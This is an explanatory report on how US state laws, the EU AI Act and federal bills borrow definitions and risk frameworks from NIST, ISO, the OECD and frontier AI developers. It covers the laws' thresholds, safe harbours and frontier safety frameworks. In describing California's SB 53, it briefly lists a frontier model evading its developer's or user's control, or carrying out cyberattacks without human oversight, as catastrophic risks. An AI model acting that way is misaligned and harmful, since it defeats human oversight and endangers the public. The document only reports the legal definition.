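NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its staff consult companies, academics and the public on drafts, but the agency decides what to publish. It cannot fine a company for ignoring its advice on AI. ISO is a private federation of national standards bodies, based in Geneva. It publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so their names begin with "ISO/IEC". The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are governments, mostly of richer countries. Its recommendations are not binding, but its member governments have agreed to the wording.

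ISO is the closest of the three to SAE. A state legislature that names a NIST document is borrowing from the federal government.

### What the documents contain

In January 2023, NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework that Congress had asked for. It divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers who in the organisation is responsible for AI risks, and *map* covers what a system is for and whom it could harm. *Measure* means testing for those harms, and *manage* means deciding what to do about them. The functions divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to a guide on JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles. One subcategory, for example, is to show how well a system performs in conditions like those in which people will use it.

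NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no pass mark, and each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. In 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, the policies and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit the results and correct what went wrong. Because these are requirements, an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. The certificate covers the company's management, not its products, so a certified company could still sell a biased hiring tool.

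ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary published in 2022, defines terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning" and describes the stages of a system's life and the roles of the people involved. It is ISO's nearest equivalent to J3016, but legislators in Colorado, Texas and Montana did not cite it for their definitions, although they all referred to a risk framework. Its main influence on American law may be indirect, since NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from those of ISO and the OECD.

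### The OECD definition

In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Cavello and colleagues trace this definition into the NIST framework and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a 2020 federal law. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, policymakers worried that older definitions might not cover systems that generate text and images. The OECD revised its definition to allow "explicit or implicit" objectives, include "content" among the outputs, and require that the system infer how to produce its outputs.

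The EU's AI Act (2024) uses the new version, as do the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the first broad state law on AI, and the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). All three write out the definition, as the Uniform Law Commission did with most of SAE's terms, and each changes it. The New York State Senate's bill S 1169, the *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025), follows the older wording.

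| | EU AI Act | Colorado, 2024 | Montana, 2025 | New York bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | "machine-based" | "machine-based" | "machine learning-based" | "machine-based" |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | "human-defined" |
| Lists "content" as an output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions autonomy | Yes | No | No | No |

Montana's extra word excludes software that follows rules people wrote by hand, however complicated the rules are. Similarly, the EU states in the introduction to its Act that the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. In Colorado, a company with such software would have had to argue that the software did not "infer" anything.

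Under the New York bill, a lawyer could dispute whether a chatbot's essay counts as a prediction, recommendation or decision. This ambiguity may seldom matter, because most of the bill's duties concern decisions about jobs, housing, credit and the like.

Colorado's legislators borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system but used their own terms to narrow the law. Most duties applied only to a "high-risk" system, one that made or was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about something like a loan, a job or a place at a school. The OECD's definition is broad enough to cover many spam filters, so the legislators exempted spam filters, calculators and spell-checkers unless they made or were a substantial factor in such a decision.

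### Colorado's duty and defence

Writing rules on risk from scratch is slow. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour et al., 2023), a report on lessons from other industries for AI standards, draws on workshops where speakers said that a new federal workplace safety standard could take 10 to 12 years. Colorado's legislators instead used existing frameworks in two places, with different wording in each.

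Deployers, the businesses that use a high-risk system, had to have a risk management policy that was "reasonable considering" the latest version of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. Whether a policy was reasonable also depended on the size of the business, the kind of system and the sensitivity of the data. A lender with 60 employees could have departed from NIST's advice and argued that its policy was reasonable for its size. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc describes this as a duty to have a policy that "aligns with" one of the frameworks, which is stricter than the act's wording.

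The defence was also open to developers, but it was harder to use. The company had to discover and cure its violation through user feedback, testing or internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework or one the attorney general designated. The company had to prove all this, and the defence applied only in actions brought by the attorney general, not in private lawsuits.

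A company could have passed an audit to show that it met ISO/IEC 42001. Compliance with the NIST framework would have been much harder to prove, because NIST wrote it as advice and didn't specify when an organisation has done enough. The attorney general could have made rules to settle this.

The act never took effect. Its start date had already been postponed from February to 30 June 2026 when a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. When Fryc wrote, the revision was still a proposal from a state working group, and it removed the references to outside standards. The legislature enacted that change, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST, ISO or any other outside risk framework. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit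 by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to concerns about overregulation. The new act drops many procedural duties, including impact assessments, and focuses on informing people when a machine has influenced a decision about them and letting them request human review. Once deployers no longer had to run a risk management programme, the state no longer needed an outside document to judge it by.

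The new act also dropped the OECD's definition. It covers "automated decision-making technology", which "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" for decisions about individuals. This definition doesn't require inference, so a fixed formula that adds up points on a loan application could count if it materially influences the decision. The definition is broader than the OECD's in this respect, although the new act imposes fewer requirements on companies.

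### Texas's safe harbour

Texas passed its AI law in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Fryc describes it as giving a defence to companies that comply with NIST's framework, but the protection in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) is narrower.

A defendant is not liable if it "discovers a violation" through feedback, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines or through an internal review. Only the internal review route also requires that the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or with another recognised framework.

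Suppose two companies break the Texas law. One has followed NIST's framework closely but learns of its violation through a letter from the attorney general. The other has never read the framework but finds its violation in a routine test. Only the second company has this protection.

The choice of a profile on generative AI is also odd, because much of it would be irrelevant to a company that uses a simple model to screen tenants. Such a company would probably rely on the reference to "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework, which presumably includes NIST's main one.

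The protection has limited value because several of the law's main prohibitions require intent. For example, a company breaks the rule on discrimination only if it develops or deploys a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that did this deliberately already knows about the violation and cannot discover it, so the clause mostly helps companies whose staff acted without their managers' knowledge. Texas also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care and allows 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue. A careful lawyer would still want the defence, because penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot cure.

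### Montana's duty for critical infrastructure

Montana's law mainly protects people's right to own and use computers against government restrictions. It places one duty on AI users. When a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, the deployer must write a risk management policy that "is reasonable and considers" the latest NIST framework, an ISO standard or another recognised framework. The bill's title shows that legislators had earlier proposed requiring a way to shut the system down, but replaced that requirement with the policy.

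The duty is easy to meet. A deployer that reads the NIST framework and rejects most of it has still considered it, although the deployer must show that the resulting policy is reasonable. The deployer writes the policy "after deploying the system", with no deadline. A plan written to meet federal requirements also satisfies the duty.

Montana's legislators miscopied the number of an ISO standard, writing "ISO/IEC 4200" when they evidently meant 42001. The error remains in the codified law, the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure Controlled By Critical Artificial Intelligence System* (2025). ISO 4200 covers the dimensions of steel tubes. A court would almost certainly correct the number, since the law describes the cited standard as an "artificial intelligence standard".

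Montana's act counts an AI system as "critical" only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", but the act does not define that term. Colorado's 2024 act used the same term and defined it as a decision on matters such as lending, jobs and housing. If a judge applied Colorado's definition in Montana, software that opens the gates of a dam would make no consequential decisions, and the dam's operator would need no policy. Cavello and colleagues warn that drafters often reuse a definition but leave out the companion terms that limited it.

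| | Colorado, 2024 | Texas, 2025 | Montana, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative words | Policy "must be reasonable considering"; defence if "otherwise in compliance with" | "substantially complies with" | Policy that "is reasonable and considers" |
| NIST document | Risk Management Framework, latest version | Generative AI Profile, most recent version | Risk Management Framework, latest version |
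| ISO document | 42001 | None named | "4200" |
| Other frameworks | Yes, if at least as strict | Yes, if recognised | Yes, if recognised |
| Status | Repealed before it took effect | In force | In force |

California's and New York's laws on frontier models instead make developers disclose how they use outside standards.

### Naming a framework or letting an official choose

The phrase "another recognised framework" does not specify who must recognise the framework. A company might rely on its own trade association's principles and learn only in court whether they qualify.

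Washington's House Bill 2157 names the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in its text. As Fryc describes the bill, it would presume that a developer or deployer following either one conforms to the law. For deployers, it would also accept a similarly rigorous standard, with a presumption that the state could rebut. Companies would know in advance that either named document was a safe choice, but legislators would have to amend the law to remove one.

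New York's S 1169 would require a risk management policy that conforms to the NIST framework or to another standard that the attorney general designates. Fryc presents the power to designate standards as unusual, though Colorado's 2024 act gave its attorney general a similar one. Unlike under S 1169, a Colorado company could also have argued for a framework that nobody had designated.

Having the attorney general designate the standard puts an elected official in charge of the choice and lets companies look up which standard applies before they act. It also avoids much of the constitutional objection to letting a private body change the law. However, the attorney general would both choose the standard and prosecute companies for failing to meet it, and the office may not have the engineers to judge whether a new framework is sound.

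The New York bill also refers to a fixed edition, defining "ISO 42001" as the edition of 18 December 2023. The state Senate passed the bill in June 2025. The bill's page on the tracker FastDemocracy, *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems*, shows that the Senate sent it to the Assembly on 3 June 2026 and lists no Assembly passage.

### The EU's harmonised standards

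The EU gives technical standards a stronger and more formal role. Its AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems. For example, a system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but an engineer cannot test for that without knowing what counts as appropriate. European standards are meant to supply the detail through a four-step process.

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. It did this for the AI Act in May 2023, asking for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
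2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts the standards. National standards bodies comment on the drafts and vote on them.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against its request. If the standard is satisfactory, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a *harmonised standard* under the Act.
4. A company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity. Regulators take its system to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

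A company may ignore the standard and prove in another way that it meets the Act, but this usually costs more and is less certain. For some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, a company may assess its own system only if it fully applies harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must pay an outside body to do so.

The Commission did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood, because that standard helps an organisation pursue its own objectives, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. CEN and CENELEC therefore drafted a separate quality management standard and released it for public comment in October 2025.

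The standards missed the Commission's deadline of the end of April 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies risked having to meet the requirements before the details were finished. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties instead. They would start once standards and other support were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

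In May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay the Act, as Goodwin notes. If the Commission's latest dates hold, companies will begin to rely on the standards more than four years after the Commission requested them. The EU passed a law that depended on standards nobody had yet written, so drafting delays directly affected when the law could sensibly apply. Legislators writing vehicle laws never had this problem, because SAE had finished J3016 before they cited it.

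### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

A NIST or ISO document can affect a company's liability even in a state with no AI law. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts have long let both sides use industry standards as evidence of what was reasonable. Fryc quotes a South Carolina appeals court, which in a 2000 case about a child hurt on a school playground called such evidence "often highly probative when defining a standard of care". In 2012 a federal court in Florida accepted advisory guidelines as evidence against a cruise line, though not as conclusive evidence.

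Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to decide which emergency patients to see first. The tool rates an elderly man as low priority, and he dies in the waiting room. His family's expert testifies that the hospital never tested the tool on older patients, although the NIST framework advises testing in conditions similar to actual use. The hospital can reply that the framework is voluntary and that few hospitals follow it. The judge would probably let the jury hear both arguments and decide what a careful hospital would have done.

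The rules differ when someone sues over a defective product, because the maker can be liable even if it was careful. According to Fryc, most states still let juries hear about industry standards in these cases, but a minority do not. A company that followed a standard may also still owe punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a Tennessee case about a child killed when a minivan's seat collapsed, the company had followed industry standards but failed to warn about a remaining risk it knew of.

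Fryc writes that courts already use documents like the NIST framework to define reasonable care in AI cases, but the cases cited do not show this. Those on the use of standards involve playgrounds, cruise ships, cars and tyres, and the AI case, over a chatbot made by Character Technologies, is cited for a different point, about defective products. It is still reasonable to predict that judges will treat NIST's framework as they have treated other guidelines.

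The prediction matters for Colorado, where the legislature removed references to NIST and ISO from its AI law but did not stop lawyers from using their documents in ordinary lawsuits. Under the new act, compliance is also no defence to a claim under other laws. A Colorado company that drops its NIST programme because the state no longer asks for one could still have to explain that decision to a jury.

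### How far the comparison with J3016 holds

The biggest difference between these documents and J3016 is that J3016 determines whom a law applies to, while the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 help determine how well a company has behaved once the law applies. In Colorado's repeal, legislators deleted every reference to NIST and ISO, and the act still had a clear scope. If Nevada's legislators deleted J3016 from their chapter on autonomous vehicles, nobody could tell which cars it covered. A carmaker can escape Nevada's special rules by designing a feature for Level 2, but a company cannot escape Colorado's or Montana's law by classifying itself differently under the NIST framework.

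The OECD's definition serves a purpose more like J3016's, but governments agreed to it and legislatures copied it into their own texts, so nobody in Montana has to consult the OECD to find out what the state's law means. A power station operator who wants to consider ISO/IEC 42001, however, has to buy a copy from ISO or a reseller, whereas J3016 and the NIST framework are free.

Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo argue that users can abandon a bad standard. Their argument is stronger for AI than for vehicles, because Colorado, Texas and Montana accepted alternatives to the documents their laws named, and the EU lets companies prove conformity without using its harmonised standards.

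Self-assessment is a problem with both kinds of borrowing. A Texas company first judges for itself whether it "substantially complies" with a framework, much as a carmaker assigns its own level. The company's judgement is harder to check than the carmaker's, because two competent auditors could read the same 72 subcategories and disagree about whether the company had done enough.

Updates are a problem for NIST and ISO documents too. Texas and Montana refer to the newest version of NIST's documents without requiring a state official to approve it. The EU is more careful, since a revised standard brings no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes a reference to it. Nevada has a similar safeguard for J3016.

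With NIST, the risk is political as well as technical because NIST, unlike SAE's committee, answers to the president. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise its framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Under Montana's wording, operators of critical infrastructure would have to consider the revised version as soon as NIST published it, without a vote by the state's legislature.

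## How frontier developers' terms enter AI legislation

Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, borrow terms from companies that, unlike NIST and ISO, build such models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They clearly wrote one of the five most important terms and helped to write another. The other three came mainly from a university, the White House and older writing about disasters. The claim by some critics that the companies wrote the terms of the laws that regulate them is therefore only partly true.

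### Where five terms came from

California's legal definition of *foundation model* came mostly from academics and European legislators, not AI companies. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in August 2021 for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The European Parliament used the term in its June 2023 version of the EU's AI Act and added that such a model is "designed for generality of output". EU negotiators later replaced the term with "general-purpose AI model", but California's legislators adopted the Parliament's wording almost exactly in 2025.

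Frontier developers helped bring the term *frontier model* into AI legislation. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by researchers including some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, used the term for highly capable foundation models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. That definition would be hard to use in a statute because the threshold changes as new models are released. Legislators kept the term but replaced the capability test with a count of computing operations, an approach *Frontier AI Regulation* had discussed.

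The threshold of 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than that many "integer or floating-point operations", meaning single steps of arithmetic. The figure was meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set a better one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number and the phrase remain in state law.

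The term *catastrophic risk* is older than any of these companies. Academics had published a large collection on global catastrophic risks by 2008, and Congress defined a similar term in a 2022 law on disaster planning. Anthropic and OpenAI both used the term in their 2023 policies, but with a threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas California's is $1 billion. The dangers on California's list, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, are much closer to those on the companies' lists.

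The critics are right about one term, *frontier safety framework*. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company named dangerous abilities to test for and described what it would do if a model had them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, helped develop the idea, but the companies wrote the documents themselves.

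State legislators then made the practice compulsory. Bills in California, New York and Michigan all required major developers to publish "Safety and Security Protocols" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's legislators later renamed these "frontier AI frameworks" and limited the requirement to large developers, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

A bill can also borrow a company's idea without the company drafting it. The California Legislature listed three advocacy groups, none of them an AI laboratory, as the sources of California's bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

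### California's law and New York's

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained or begun to train one. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a framework.

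The framework must deal with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
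- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is law but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, complaining that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

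The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its text with California's. The original act required a frontier model to exceed 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York now uses California's definition of a frontier model. It also defines large developers by revenue instead of computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act will apply to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

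A company that trains one model for both states will therefore need to classify it only once, the benefit that supporters of common definitions hoped for with vehicles. The states achieved this by copying text instead of referring to an outside document.

### A model on either side of the line

Suppose a company trains a model with 800 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 20 trillion pieces of text. Engineers often estimate the computing needed for training by multiplying these two figures and then multiplying the result by six. The estimate for this model is 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 4% below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶. The model is therefore not a frontier model under the law, and if the company has trained nothing larger, SB 53 does not apply to the company.

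The company then spends another 5 × 10²⁴ operations on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification towards the total, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total is now 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations, so the company has a frontier model.

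A company's duties depend on its revenue, even when the risk from the model is the same. If the company took in $600 million last year, it must publish a framework, follow it, and report on its risk assessments when it releases the model. If it took in $400 million, it doesn't need a framework, but it must still publish a more limited report and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

The threshold is easier to apply than SAE's levels, because regulators can check a company's computing records instead of determining what its engineers intended. But it is a rough guide to danger, because a rival with better methods might train a more capable model with half the computing and have no duties.

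A developer can also use a large model to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well, a technique called *distillation*. New York's original act covered some of these smaller models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. California's definition has no such provision. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

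### Following rules that the company wrote

The definitions determine which companies the law covers, but those companies decide much of what they must do to comply. Both states' laws specify what harm counts as catastrophic, and each developer sets the thresholds at which it treats a model as capable of causing that harm. Davis Polk, another law firm, describes the published frameworks as explaining "the developer's approach to establishing" those thresholds.

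Suppose two laboratories test their models and find that both can help a biology student make a known pathogen, but neither can help an expert design a new one. The first laboratory has promised extra safeguards once a model can help the student, and the second only once a model can help the expert. Only the first must now add safeguards, though the two models are equally dangerous. California could penalise the first laboratory for breaking its promise, but not the second, whose promise does not yet apply.

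SB 53 goes further than Nevada's use of J3016. In Nevada, a carmaker chooses its own level, but all carmakers use the same definitions of the levels. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own scale and places its models on it.

The duty to comply still matters. Before 2026, a laboratory that ignored its own policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit over deceptive statements. Now California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But precise promises are easier to break, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to write a vaguer framework.

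Developers must cover the required subjects in their frameworks, even those they find awkward. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists some of what a framework must cover, including how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased *model weights* (the trained parameters, which anyone could use to run the model) and governs its internal use of frontier models. A developer would break the law by omitting internal use from its framework, but might still comply if it covered the subject badly.

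### "Industry-consensus best practices"

California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not define that last phrase or require the open procedures that federal policy expects of a consensus body. If the few companies able to train frontier models agreed on a practice among themselves, they could reasonably call it an industry consensus.

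This could hold standards down, because a test that only one cautious laboratory runs is not yet a consensus. The duty is also mainly to explain, so a company that described a practice and gave its reasons for rejecting it would probably comply.

The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting about a thousand participants, including the developers. The code distinguishes best practice, which providers of such models accept, from the *state of the art*, which goes beyond it. It often sets the state of the art as its standard, so a company can fall short even if it does the same as its rivals.

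Developers still write their own frameworks under the code. They define risk tiers for each model and the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. But they must justify these choices and send the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Every signatory must also assess four risks named in the code, including harmful manipulation, which is not on California's list.

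Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act, which imposes the underlying duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of "an emerging consensus" across state and international rules that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. How closely anyone checks those frameworks still varies a good deal.

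### When a company rewrites its framework

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards could not keep up with a model's dangerous abilities. It removed its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and lets it change the framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or find the justification adequate.

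The February change may not have triggered that rule. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The duty to follow the framework does not cover promises that appear only in the voluntary document, although SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company can therefore keep its most demanding promises out of the document that the state enforces.

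The timing of SB 53's disclosure requirement is another weakness. Suppose a developer's framework under the law bars the release of any model that crosses a certain threshold, and its new model crosses it on Monday. The company raises the threshold on Tuesday and releases the model on Wednesday. Read literally, SB 53 would give the company 30 days to explain the change, and by then millions of people might be using the model. The attorney general could look for a misleading statement or argue that the company broke the old framework before changing it, but either case would be hard to make.

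The requirement to explain is still useful because reporters, employees and investors can compare the company's dated statement with what it does later. A legislature could go further by delaying material changes until an official has reviewed them, or by barring a company from applying a weaker threshold to a model it has already tested.

### The defence of starting with companies' frameworks

The best defence of this arrangement is that legislators had no other detailed text to start from. In 2023 hardly anyone outside the laboratories could test whether an unreleased model would help to make a weapon, and no government publication, including NIST's framework, set thresholds for when such help became too dangerous. A legislature that wrote its own thresholds would have been guessing, and would have needed a new vote each time researchers found that a threshold was wrong.

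In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier, tougher bill that would have made developers liable if they failed to take reasonable care. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the later bills' emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

This is a reasonable defence of what California did in 2025, but a less persuasive reason to leave the thresholds with companies permanently. Officials can now compare the thresholds in companies' published frameworks and adopt the stricter ones as a minimum for everyone, which nobody could have done in 2022.

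OpenAI published a federal plan in June 2026 that would require government skill in assessing AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the plan's requirement to assess models before release would carry force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that tests AI models, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. But the institute also pointed out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government might run the assessments itself, faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could.

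### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main frontier AI proposals before Congress in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

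The three bills differ in how much they would leave to the developer. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would differ most from California's approach, because models would have to meet government-set safety standards and government evaluators would work inside the companies.

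An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act shows how much can depend on who is allowed to change a definition. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revision. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies California's definition of a foundation model almost word for word and uses the same 10²⁶ threshold.

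| | Operations used in training | Developers with the fullest duties | Who may change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | The legislature, though the state's financial regulator can make rules under the act |
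| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption | Any provider of a model with systemic risk | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | A Commerce Department official, but only upwards |

The July text would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the computing threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it. The official would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". This is odd, because better algorithms let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

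The financial thresholds also differ from California's. Under the July text, a developer would have to publish a framework if, over 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would therefore need a framework once it trained a frontier model, though it would not need one in California.

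Small changes in wording can matter as much as the numbers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that a June draft of the federal legislation left out the requirement that catastrophic harm come from a single incident. Under that draft, a model that stole $2 billion through thousands of small frauds could have posed a catastrophic risk. The July text restored the requirement, so those thefts would probably no longer count.

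The July text copies California's 30-day rule for justifying changes to a framework but adds two checks. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, and an outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework. For the largest developers, a licensed private organisation would also assess whether the framework was adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still objected that the text would leave decisions about releasing dangerous models to the developers.

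Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, complained that the July text established the Under Secretary's office only through a definition. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year and special hiring powers for CAISI, which the July text never mentions. An official without staff would probably struggle to write minimum requirements in 180 days and might copy the companies' frameworks.

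In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating to lawmakers. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Both figures match those in California's law, and the damage figure is far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

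The investor David Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill set the computing threshold at 10²⁵ and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it might make it harder to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft within days (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

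## Whether private drafting gives industry too much power over the law

Anthropic needs Congress to pass the bill it drafted, but people who draft a definition that a law already relies on can have more power, because they may be able to change whom the law covers without a vote. Critics of private drafting object to this power even when the definitions are good.

### The democratic objection

If a US agency wants to bring more vehicles under a safety rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, accept comments, give reasons and defend them in court if sued. SAE's committee has no such legal duties when it changes the boundary between two levels of driving automation. Voters did not choose its members and cannot remove them.

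The objection is stronger when the subject is less technical. In a 2021 article on the draft of the EU's AI Act, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards, cite the article when they concede that AI standards can involve value choices.

Suppose one draft of a European standard lets a company stop looking for bias in its hiring software once the software shortlists women at 80% of the rate for men, and another draft sets the figure at 95%. An engineer can measure whether the software meets either figure, but choosing between them means deciding how large a disadvantage women should have to accept. If the Commission approved the standard, a company that followed it would gain a presumption of conformity with the law, even though no legislator had voted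 on the figure.

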